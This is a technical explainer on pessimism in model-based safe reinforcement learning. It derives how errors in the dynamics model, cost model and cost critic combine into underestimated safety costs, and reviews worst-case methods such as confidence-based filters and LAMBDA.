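# Pessimism about dynamics, cost models and cost critics in model-based safe reinforcement learning

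## What model-based safe reinforcement learning estimates, and what pessimism means

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events, and looks for a policy that earns high reward while keeping cost low. In the model-based version, the agent first learns a simulator of its surroundings from recorded experience and does most of its practising there, which is useful where real mistakes cause damage. The agent then judges its safety by the simulator's predictions, some of which are wrong. Pessimism means allowing for these errors by using cost estimates that are deliberately high wherever the agent is uncertain.

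### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

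$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The cost budget $d$ is the largest expected total cost a policy may incur.

A warehouse robot might earn reward for each box it delivers and incur a cost of 1 on every step when it touches a shelf or stands in a lane reserved for people, and 0 otherwise. For scale, *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) tested simulated robots over episodes of 1,000 steps with an undiscounted cost budget of 25.

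A budget like this limits the average cost. A robot that incurs no cost in 39 of 40 episodes but spends the whole of the fortieth in the pedestrian lane has an average cost of exactly 25, so it stays within the budget. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) warns that an acceptable expected cost does not rule out individual disasters. It also distinguishes hazards whose cost the agent underestimates from hazards missing from the cost function. Pessimism can help only with the first kind.

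Many algorithms handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$. They train the policy to maximise expected reward minus $\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$, raising $\lambda$ while cost is over budget and lowering it while cost is under. The multiplier sets the weight on estimated cost but does not correct errors in the estimate.

### The loop and its three learned parts

A model-based agent works in a cycle. It acts in the real environment and records what happens. It uses these records to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a cost model, which predicts the cost of one step. It then simulates rollouts, which are trajectories of a fixed number of steps $H$ that start from recorded states. It uses the rollouts to train a cost critic, a network that estimates total future cost under the current policy. A reward model and a reward critic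 do the same for reward. The agent uses these estimates to improve the policy, then repeats the cycle with the new policy.

Training alternates between improving the model with real experience and improving the policy with simulated experience. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that tuning the model to raise its own predicted reward wouldn't make it more accurate. With their settings, As and colleagues report about 12 million simulated steps of policy and critic training for each real episode, so nearly all the policy's training data comes from the model.

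A standard way to put the three parts together gives the predicted cost of a policy as

$$\hat J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat c(\hat s_t,a_t)\;+\;\gamma^H\,\hat V_c(\hat s_H)\Big].$$

The dynamics model produces the simulated states $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_H$. The cost model $\hat c$ assigns a cost to each state, and the critic $\hat V_c$ estimates the total cost after step $H$. For the warehouse robot, the dynamics model predicts where it will be after turning left, the cost model predicts whether that spot is in the pedestrian lane, and the critic estimates the cost the robot will incur after the simulated steps end. An error in any of the three changes the estimated total cost.

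The critic can supply most of the cost estimate. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) simulates 14 steps with a discount of 0.99. If the cost per step were constant and the task never ended, those steps would account for about 13% of the discounted total, and the critic would have to supply the other 87%. The critic also depends on the dynamics and cost models, because it learns from rollouts they generated.

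### What the agent doesn't know, and how it measures that

Wendl and colleagues write the true dynamics as $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t$, which separates two kinds of uncertainty. The noise $\omega_t$ is aleatoric. For example, the robot's wheels slip a little differently each time, and more data won't change that. Uncertainty about the function $f$ is epistemic, as when the robot doesn't know how it will move in aisle nine because it has never driven there, but would learn this from a few trips. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction, describing aleatoric uncertainty as inherent in the domain and epistemic uncertainty as inherent in the agent.

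The distinction matters because the expected cost in a CMDP already averages over aleatoric noise, such as wheel slips. A perfect model would include that noise, so its cost estimate would need no added margin. Limiting the cost of unlucky runs, and not only the average, requires a different constraint. Pessimism here means adding a margin for epistemic uncertainty, and that margin should shrink as data come in.

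The common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several networks separately on the agent's data. Each network typically predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance estimates the noise, and the spread among the means, called ensemble disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The networks' predictions should be similar where data are plentiful but may differ where data are sparse. Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation across the ensemble and report that it was reliable in their experiments.

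The Bayesian alternative puts a probability distribution over the model's parameters and updates it on the data. Each sample from the resulting posterior is a complete model that is plausible given the data. Exact updating is infeasible for large networks, so As and colleagues approximate the posterior by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the successive weights that gradient descent produces during training. They chose this method mainly because it takes less memory and computation than an ensemble. Both this method and ensembles are approximations, and they can fail in the same way, because networks that share an architecture and a dataset can agree on a wrong prediction.

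From the best guess $\mu_n$ and the uncertainty $\sigma_n$ after $n$ episodes, Wendl and colleagues build a plausible set, the models that the data do not rule out:

$$\mathcal F_n=\big\{\tilde f:\ |\tilde f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{ for every } (s,a)\big\}.$$

The factor $\beta_n$ sets the width of the bounds. The model is called well-calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $f$ lies inside these bounds at every state and action and in every episode so far. This is much stronger than everyday calibration, which requires a forecaster's 90% intervals to contain the truth nine times in ten. A model could be calibrated in the everyday sense on its recorded data and still make large errors in aisle nine. Practitioners can widen or narrow the bounds after training to match the errors they observe, but that checks calibration only where they have observations.

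### Why the optimiser finds the underestimates

Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true cost of 30, which exceeds the budget of 25. The model's cost estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 5. An agent that chooses the policy with the lowest estimated cost will choose the one with the most negative error. That estimate averages about 22.3, which is within budget, and with a thousand candidates it averages about 13.8. The agent therefore tends to underestimate the cost of the policy it chooses, even though the model's estimates are unbiased before selection.

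Researchers call this model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, a 2021 account of practical robot learning, describes it as the optimiser finding regions of the state space where an imperfect model is wrongly optimistic. Policy training also searches for high reward, and does so far more thoroughly than picking from a list of a thousand. If the pedestrian lane is the shortest route and the cost model is imprecise near its edges, the search will tend towards policies that enter the lane.

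*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two dynamics models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that on large policy sets this is essentially unavoidable unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. The theorem concerns reward, but it also applies to cost if cost is treated as negative reward. It proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the damage will be large. In a CMDP, a model can also fail in a way the definition misses. If it ranks every policy correctly but understates all their costs by a third, policies that are well over budget will appear to satisfy the constraint.

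Shmueli and Shperberg compared the model's simulated cost with real cost over 14-step windows in 18 training runs. The model underestimated cost in 17 of them, and the exception was a run with almost no real cost. The underestimate was 33% in a simulated StarCraft battle with a budget of zero casualties and 35% on a simulated running robot with a budget of 25. They did not isolate selection by the optimiser as the cause, though such selection would produce a consistent bias in this direction.

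*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), however, found that a trained policy's predicted and real returns were highly correlated on a hopping-robot task, and concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if rollouts are short enough. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports similarly small gaps between predicted and real returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributes them to a short horizon and replanning at every step. Both results concern reward, on one task each. Unsafe events are often rare in the data, so accurate reward predictions may not mean accurate cost predictions. With shorter rollouts, more of the estimated total also comes from the critic, which has errors of its own.

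Pessimism is the usual remedy because adding a margin to every estimate can make the agent reject a policy it would otherwise accept. In the example with ten policies, a margin of 10 raises the winner's average estimate to 32.3, and the agent rejects that policy. With a thousand policies, the same margin raises the winner's average estimate only to 23.8, which still looks safe. A margin that is adequate for one policy chosen in advance is too small for the policy with the most flattering estimate in a large search. Wang and colleagues make the corresponding point about learned models, that average calibration does not show that the plans an agent selects are calibrated.

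The strong definition of calibration deals with exactly this. If the true dynamics lie in the plausible set, then for every policy at once the highest cost under any model in the set is at least the true cost:

$$\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal F_n}J_c(\pi,\tilde f)\;\ge\;J_c(\pi,f)\quad\text{for all }\pi .$$

Any policy whose worst-case cost is at most $d$ is also safe in reality with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the agent knows the cost function and can compute the maximum. This holds however extensively the optimiser searches. Most practical methods relax at least one of the two conditions.

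Pessimism also reduces reward. As Wendl and colleagues note, the best safe policy may at first lie outside the set that the agent can certify, because some plausible model predicts that it is unsafe. To certify that policy, the agent needs data from the places it is avoiding. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) calls this a fundamental conflict, because learning an accurate model requires encountering potentially unsafe states, while avoiding them perfectly would require knowing beforehand where the hazards are.

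A method can omit the margin. Shmueli and Shperberg concluded that they could not compute a useful one, because their recorded data gave no informative bound on the dynamics model's error. They instead set the Lagrange multiplier from the measured cost of real episodes, which ties it to the real constraint however biased the model is. However, the multiplier changes only after the agent has incurred the cost, and their analysis doesn't limit the number of episodes that go over budget. In their StarCraft tests, their method met 5 of the 12 nonzero casualty limits with 100,000 interactions.

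### Whose uncertainty, and where the margin goes

Methods that add a margin differ in which uncertainty they measure and where they apply the margin, two choices that are easy to confuse. The uncertainty may be in the dynamics model, the cost model or the critic. The margin can be applied when choosing the simulated dynamics, to the cost of each step, or to the critic's estimate of long-run cost.

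Sometimes the uncertain component is also the one to which a method applies its pessimistic margin. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent trains four cost critics and uses the highest of their estimates, so both the disagreement and the margin are in the critic's estimates. As and colleagues instead simulate the same policy under several sampled dynamics models and keep the largest total cost. Their method is uncertain about the dynamics, but it adds the margin to the total cost by choosing the model that makes that total largest.

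Wendl and colleagues split the answers in a way that invites misreading. They replace the cost of each step by

$$c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive weight. This is a penalty on the cost, but $\sigma_n$ has one component for each dimension of the state and measures uncertainty about the next state. What the agent pays for is ignorance of the dynamics, expressed in units of cost.

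Paint on the floor doesn't change how the warehouse robot's wheels roll, so after enough driving elsewhere, the dynamics ensemble's members may predict nearly the same path across the pedestrian lane. The penalty added to the cost there will then be close to zero. If the cost model has never learned that the lane is off limits, the predicted cost will also be close to zero, and the penalty won't protect the agent from that error.

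*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a less formal design. It defines a signal called fear as a weighted sum of predicted safety cost and the uncertainty of an ensemble that predicts both next states and costs. The errors this signal can detect depend on whether the uncertainty term includes the ensemble's state predictions, its cost predictions, or both.

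## How errors in the dynamics, the cost model and the critic add up

The size of a model's error is a poor guide to how far it distorts the cost estimate. A cost model can be badly wrong about the pedestrian lane without affecting the estimate for a policy that never takes the warehouse robot near it, and a dynamics model can misplace the robot by half a metre and still predict the right total cost. An exact formula for the distortion follows from applying the definition of expected cost one step at a time.

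### Deriving the gap

Write $P(s,a)$ for the true distribution of the next state and $\hat P(s,a)$ for the learned one. Let $V_c(s)$ be the true cost value of a state, meaning the expected discounted total of the true cost when the agent follows the policy $\pi$ from $s$ in the real environment. The agent doesn't know $V_c$, but it satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits future cost into the cost of this step and the cost of everything after it:

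$$V_c(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(s,a)}V_c(s')\Big].$$

Assume that costs are bounded, that $\gamma<1$, and that real and simulated runs start from the same distribution of states. Now imagine a run that follows the learned dynamics for $j$ steps and the true dynamics from then on, and that incurs the true cost throughout. Its expected cost is

$$W_j=\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{j-1}\gamma^t c(\hat s_t,a_t)+\gamma^j V_c(\hat s_j)\Big],$$

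where $\hat{\mathbb E}$ averages over rollouts in the learned model. With $j=0$ the run is entirely real, so $W_0=J_c(\pi)$. Applying the Bellman equation to the last term gives

$$W_j=\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{j}\gamma^t c(\hat s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\hat s_j,a_j)}V_c(s')\Big].$$

The run $W_{j+1}$ has the same costs up to step $j$ but takes one more transition from the model:

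$$W_{j+1}=\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{j}\gamma^t c(\hat s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim \hat P(\hat s_j,a_j)}V_c(s')\Big].$$

Subtracting removes everything except that transition:

$$W_j-W_{j+1}=\gamma^{j+1}\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\Delta(\hat s_j,a_j)\big],\qquad \Delta(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(s,a)}V_c(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(s,a)}V_c(s').$$

Summing from $j=0$ to $H-1$ cancels the intermediate runs and leaves $J_c(\pi)-W_H$ on the left. The run $W_H$ covers the same simulated states as the agent's usual estimate $\hat J_c(\pi)$, which adds $H$ steps of predicted cost to the discounted critic at the last state. The two differ only because $W_H$ uses the true cost $c$ where the agent uses $\hat c$, and the true value $V_c$ where the agent uses its critic $\hat V_c$:

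$$W_H-\hat J_c(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[c(\hat s_t,a_t)-\hat c(\hat s_t,a_t)\big]+\gamma^H\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[V_c(\hat s_H)-\hat V_c(\hat s_H)\big].$$

Adding the two results gives the identity:

$$J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat{\mathbb E}[c-\hat c]}_{\text{cost model}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,\hat{\mathbb E}[\Delta]}_{\text{dynamics}}+\underbrace{\gamma^H\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[V_c(\hat s_H)-\hat V_c(\hat s_H)\big]}_{\text{critic}}.$$

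A positive gap means that the agent underestimates its cost.

This kind of result is called the simulation lemma, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes as comparing the value of one policy under two decision processes. The derivation above follows a proof by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) in *MOPO*, a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. They adapted the proof from *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018). Their version bounds reward and assumes a known reward function and an endless rollout, so only the dynamics term appears. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) extend the result to cost in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, again with a known cost function. Their final bound is correct,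 but the version above is easier to follow because the first line of their proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and mixes two value functions.

### What each term measures

An error in the predicted state affects the dynamics term only through the change in future cost. If the model misplaces the robot by half a metre in the middle of an empty aisle, the true cost value is the same in both places and $\Delta$ is zero. At the edge of the pedestrian lane, the same half metre could separate a state with a cost value of 6 from one with a cost value of 1. Wrongly predicting the safer state at step $t$ would then add $5\gamma^{t+1}$ to the gap, and the opposite error would subtract the same amount, so the two can cancel.

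Luo and colleagues made the same observation about reward and proposed judging a model by the difference in value between the predicted and the true next state. This measure also doesn't depend on the units used for the state, whereas an ordinary distance grows a thousandfold if the robot's position is in millimetres instead of metres.

Small errors can still add up to a large one. Suppose the robot enters the lane and stays there permanently, at a cost of 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, its true discounted cost is 100. The learned model is nearly right, but it gives the robot a 1% chance of leaving the lane at each step. Leaving would save 100, so each simulated step in the lane lowers the estimated cost by $0.01\times100=1$ before discounting. With discounting, these reductions sum to 49.7 over the rollout, so the agent's estimate is about half the true cost.

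This example adapts the one Lobel and Parr (2024) use in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to prove that their bound on the gap is the best possible. The original simulation lemma of 2002 bounds the error here at 99, out of a possible 100. It multiplies the cost model's largest per-step error by $1/(1-\gamma)$ (100 here) and the probability that the dynamics model misplaces at each step by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ (9,900 here). Lobel and Parr show that this overstates how errors compound, because it counts newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. The exact identity doesn't have this problem, which arises only when a method replaces $\Delta$ with a worst case, as it must to turn the dynamics term into a penalty.

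Over a short rollout, the imbalance between the two kinds of error is smaller but remains. For 14 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, Shmueli and Shperberg derive a margin of 13.1 times the average cost-model error plus 83.2 times the average misplaced probability, if the maximum cost per step is 1. Once the misplaced probability exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any possible gap.

The cost-model term includes errors in $\hat c$ at every state the learned model visits, including states that never occur in reality. For example, if the learned dynamics let the robot clip through the corner of a shelf, the cost model has to assign a cost to a robot that is partly inside the shelf. Real driving can't produce data on such states, and it isn't obvious what their true cost would be. The identity holds only once someone has extended $c$ and $V_c$ to them. Shmueli and Shperberg have a related requirement,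 that their bound on the range of costs must cover imagined states the real system never reaches.

The critic's error has weight $\gamma^H$. For $\gamma=0.99$ this is 0.86 at $H=15$ and 0.13 at $H=200$, so the error isn't negligible even after a 200-step rollout. The agent also evaluates the critic at $\hat s_H$, and over $H$ steps the model can drift far from any state the robot has visited.

### The same gap, divided differently

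The identity above uses simulated states and weights dynamics errors by the true cost value. A second version uses real states and weights the errors by the model's prediction of future cost. Luo and colleagues prove this second version for reward, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses it in a proof, and Shmueli and Shperberg prove it for cost. Both versions are exact and give the same total, but they can attribute it to different parts of the agent.

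Suppose the robot drives into the lane on its second step, incurs a cost of 1, and then leaves with no further cost. The learned dynamics wrongly predict that it stays in the aisle, and the cost model wrongly predicts a cost of 0 in the lane. The true discounted cost is 0.99, but the agent's estimate is 0. Along the simulated path, the robot never enters the lane, so the cost-model term is zero and the dynamics term accounts for the whole 0.99. Along the real path, the robot enters the lane, where the cost model is wrong by 1. The model predicts no future cost in either the lane or the aisle, so the dynamics term is zero and the cost-model term accounts for the whole error.

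Correcting either part alone would leave the estimate at 0. So when both parts are wrong, there is no single answer to how much of the gap is due to the dynamics. An agent that takes one margin from each version and adds them could raise the estimate by 1.98 when it is only 0.99 too low.

Which version is more useful depends on what the agent can compute. One uses simulated states, which are easy to generate, but Yu and colleagues point out that its $\Delta$ term depends on the unknown true value function. The mirror version replaces that function with one the agent can calculate, but it needs real trajectories from the policy under evaluation. Luo and colleagues avoid collecting new trajectories for every candidate policy by using states from a nearby reference policy, which adds an error that grows as the two policies diverge.

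Shmueli and Shperberg estimated the terms of the mirror version from recorded data. In the StarCraft battle where their model underestimated cost by a third, the cost model's average error on recorded states was under 1% of the real cost, and the estimated dynamics term had the right sign to explain the underestimate. These results suggest that the error came from the dynamics, but they don't rule out the cost model. The dynamics term in the mirror version uses the model's predicted future cost, which includes the cost model's predictions at imagined states, so a cost model that is accurate on every recorded state can still contribute to the underestimate.

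### What the critic inherits from the model

So far the critic's error has looked like a separate quantity. It isn't separate if the agent trains the critic on simulated rollouts, as many model-based agents do. Such a critic is learning the long-run cost of the policy inside the model:

$$\hat V_\infty(s)=\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\hat c(\hat s_k,a_k)\;\Big|\;\hat s_0=s\Big].$$

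Its error then splits into the difference between reality and the model, $V_c-\hat V_\infty$, and the difference between the model and what the network managed to learn, $\hat V_\infty-\hat V_c$. The derivation above already covers the first of these, with the rollout starting at $\hat s_H$ and never ending. Substituting it into the critic term continues both sums beyond step $H$:

$$J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\hat{\mathbb E}[c-\hat c]+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\hat{\mathbb E}[\Delta]+\gamma^H\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat V_\infty(\hat s_H)-\hat V_c(\hat s_H)\big].$$

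The rollout length $H$ has dropped out of the first two sums. It now affects only the weight on the critic's own fitting error. Take a cost model that understates every step by 0.01, in a task that never ends, with perfect dynamics and a critic that fits the model perfectly:

| Rollout length $H$ | Critic's weight $\gamma^H$ | Underestimate from the simulated steps | Underestimate from the critic | Total |
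|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the rollout length shifts error between the model rollout and the critic but doesn't change the total. This matters for the common advice to keep rollouts short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound on dynamics error grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, and gives this kind of compounding as the reason some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps. Short rollouts do keep simulated states close to recorded ones, where the model is probably more accurate and the critic is trained. But if the critic was trained on the model's predictions, the estimate still includes the errors beyond step $H$.

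Only the fitting error comes from the critic alone, and it can be large. Critics usually learn from targets that include their own later estimates. Shmueli and Shperberg's critic, for example, learns from an average of simulated returns of every length up to 14 steps, each completed with the critic's own prediction. If a critic's value at every state is $\epsilon$ below the predicted cost of one step plus the critic's discounted value at the next state, these shortfalls add up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, discounting over $H=15$ steps reduces this to an underestimate of about $86\epsilon$ in the total cost.

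Training the critic partly on real transitions reduces the dynamics error it inherits from the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) updates its critic on a mixture of recorded transitions and 10-step simulated rollouts, so only some of the critic's targets come from the model. A critic trained only on recorded transitions would inherit no dynamics error, but it would still have to extrapolate when the model's rollouts reached unfamiliar states.

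### Planning without a critic, and relying on the critic alone

An agent can do without a critic in two ways. If it simulates to the end of the task, the critic term is zero and the whole gap comes from the dynamics and the cost model. If it stops after $H$ steps and ignores later costs, it in effect sets $\hat V_c$ to zero, and the critic term becomes $\gamma^H\,\hat{\mathbb E}[V_c(\hat s_H)]$, the expected discounted cost after step $H$. When costs are non-negative, this term can only make the agent underestimate the total cost.

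Thomas and colleagues describe a car that is moving too fast and is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. If a planner has no critic and its rollouts end before the impact, it would predict no cost, even with perfect dynamics and a perfect cost model. Thomas and colleagues assume that once a violation is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps, and they recommend rollouts at least that long. They also warn that prediction errors can compound more over longer rollouts.

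At the other extreme, $H=0$, the estimate is $\hat V_c(s_0)$. The cost-model and dynamics sums are empty, and the critic's error has weight 1. The model can then affect the estimate only through the critic's training. If the critic was trained on data from the model, the top row of the table applies and the critic's error includes all of the model error.

*Look Before Leap* (2025) analyses the choice between these extremes for reward and concludes that looking several steps ahead makes performance depend less on the value function's error and more on the model's. Looking ahead therefore helps when the value function is less accurate than the model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) likewise bounds the performance of a look-ahead policy with one constant for the model's error and another for the value function's. Treating the two errors as separate is reasonable when the critic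 learned from real experience, but if it learned inside the model, a worse model also makes the critic worse. A longer rollout then mostly replaces errors the critic inherited from the model with the model's own errors.

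## Pessimism by choosing the worst plausible dynamics

An agent can guard against errors that its dynamics model introduces into a cost estimate by using the highest cost that any model in the plausible set predicts for the policy. It can't calculate these errors because it doesn't know the true cost value.

### The worst-case cost value

Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, call this maximum the pessimistic cost value. For a policy $\pi$ starting in state $s$, it is

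$$\bar V_c^{\pi}(s)=\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal F_n}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ s_{t+1}=\tilde f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t\Big].$$

The expectation is over the noise $\omega_t$, and the maximum is over models. Curi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the cost function $c$, so the margin covers only errors in the dynamics.

Suppose the warehouse robot's data are consistent with three models of how it corners on a wet floor, and a policy's expected cost under them is 12, 18 and 31. The pessimistic cost value is the largest of these, 31. If the budget is 25, the agent rejects the policy, even if its best guess is the model that gives 18.

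The agent can easily check three models, but a plausible set built from confidence bounds contains every function that stays inside the bounds, which is too many to check one by one. Evaluating even one requires simulated rollouts. The agent could start from one model and keep adjusting it to raise the cost, but this search can stop at a model that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. For example, an adjustment that pushes the robot into the pedestrian lane at one corner may also carry it clear of a worse hazard at the next. The worst model also changes with the policy, so the agent would have to search again after every policy update. Wendl and colleagues and As and colleagues both call the maximisation intractable, and practical methods compute something else instead.

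### How often the adversary may choose

Researchers often picture the maximum as the choice of an adversary that sets the dynamics to make the policy as costly as possible. Under the definition above, the adversary picks one model and keeps it for the whole trajectory. Many algorithms let it pick again at every step. This can't lower the total, because the adversary is free to repeat its first choice:

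$$\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal F_n}J_c(\pi;\tilde f,\tilde f,\tilde f,\dots)\ \le\ \max_{\tilde f_0,\tilde f_1,\ldots\in\mathcal F_n}J_c(\pi;\tilde f_0,\tilde f_1,\tilde f_2,\dots).$$

The difference can be large when the plausible set is a small ensemble. Suppose the robot passes two junctions. One ensemble member predicts that it skids into the pedestrian lane at the first junction, at a cost of 10, then recovers and passes the second safely. The other member predicts a safe pass at the first junction and the same skid at the second. Each model alone gives a total cost of 10. An adversary that can switch between them produces a skid at both junctions and a total cost of 20, which neither member predicts.

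Whether 20 is too pessimistic depends on why the ensemble members disagree. If there is only one oil patch and the uncertainty is about which junction has it, the robot can't skid twice and the extra 10 is unnecessary. If the grip at one junction is independent of the grip at the other, the robot could skid at both, even though the ensemble happens not to include a model that predicts this. The single-model maximum of 10 would then be too low.

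For a plausible set made of confidence bounds, the two adversaries are much closer. The bounds apply separately at each state and action, so a single function can take its worst value at both junctions. If the task never ends and the policy depends only on the current state, the two maxima are equal under mild technical conditions. This is because the adversary then faces an ordinary discounted decision problem, which has an optimal rule that depends only on the current state and action, and such a rule is a single model. In a task with a fixed end, the adversary may still gain by changing its choice as time runs out. The drawback is that the set includes functions that no robot would follow, such as one that pulls the wheels left at one spot and right a centimetre further on.

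### Learning the worst case as an action

Curi and colleagues turn the search over functions into a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. They write every model in the plausible set as

$$\tilde f(s,a)=\mu_n(s,a)+\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\odot\eta(s,a),\qquad \eta(s,a)\in[-1,1]^m ,$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions of the state and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the nominal model. Setting a component to $1$ or $-1$ moves the predicted next state to the edge of its confidence interval. If the nominal model predicts that the robot will stop 0.5 m from the lane and $\beta_n\sigma_n$ is 0.2 m, then $\eta$ selects a distance between 0.3 m and 0.7 m.

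Choosing $\eta$ now has the same form as choosing an action. With the policy held fixed, the pessimistic cost value satisfies a Bellman equation with a maximum inside it:

$$\bar V_c^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{\eta\in[-1,1]^m}\mathbb E_{\omega}\,\bar V_c^{\pi}\big(\mu_n(s,a)+\beta_n\sigma_n(s,a)\odot\eta+\omega\big)\Big].$$

A standard algorithm can learn $\eta$ entirely in simulation, using cost as the reward. It has to learn long-run consequences, because the most damaging push isn't always towards the nearest hazard. A push that incurs no cost now may put the robot on course for a busier junction.

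This approach can underestimate the worst-case cost, which is unsafe. Every admissible $\eta$ describes a plausible model, so the cost it produces can't exceed the true maximum, and it falls below that maximum if training stops early or the network for $\eta$ is too simple. The formal guarantee assumes that the networks are expressive enough and that training finds the exact solution.

Curi and colleagues use the pessimistic value in two stages. They first train a backup policy solely for low worst-case cost, using gradient descent on the policy to lower the pessimistic value and gradient ascent on $\eta$ to raise it. A separate policy, trained for reward by any method, then proposes the actions. At each step, a filter searches for the action closest to the proposed one for which the next state's expected pessimistic value, under the worst $\eta$, stays below a threshold $\xi$. Because that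 value already includes the worst-case future cost under the backup policy, the filter needs to optimise only one action and one $\eta$ at a time. If the current state's value is above the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, every unsafe state has a value of at least 1, so a threshold below 1 excludes them all. The guarantee covers only a finite number of steps, because unbounded noise would eventually push a system out of any bounded safe region. It also requires the worst-case value to fall on average at each step under the backup policy, and some systems have no policy that achieves this.

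Curi and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated systems, using an ensemble of five networks and 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. One was an aircraft whose pitch angle started at −0.2 radians and had to stay below zero, and only the filter avoided violations on this task. The other was Half-Cheetah, a running robot with a limit on its smoothed forward speed. The filter and a planner called Safe-CEM both avoided violations here, and the filter earned more reward. Curi and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the backup each system needs, because the robot slows down if it does nothing but the aircraft needs a learned recovery. They didn't test a filter that used only the nominal model, so the results support the whole design more than they support its worst-case step.

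### Keeping the worst of five sampled models

As and colleagues replaced the search for a worst model with random sampling. Their 2022 method, LAMBDA, learns from camera images through a world model, a network that compresses what the robot sees into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. They use SWAG, the Gaussian approximation to the posterior. From each starting state, the algorithm estimates the worst-case cost as follows:

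1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior, which gives one complete world model.
2. Simulate a sequence of 15 steps in it under the current policy.
3. Add up the estimated cost values along the sequence, each of which combines simulated costs with the cost critic's prediction of later cost.
4. Repeat until there are $N=5$ totals, and keep the largest.

LAMBDA also keeps the largest value for reward, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. The two maxima can come from different models. For example, the reward estimate may come from a model in which the robot glides through a gap, and the cost estimate from one in which it hits the side.

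The model stays the same within one sequence, but the procedure in effect gives an adversary a new choice of model each time a training target ends with the critic's prediction (bootstrapping). The paper's Algorithm 2 trains the cost critic on the values selected by the maximum, so the critic learns to predict a worst-of-five cost. The next round of sequences ends with that critic's predictions, and the algorithm takes the worst of five again.

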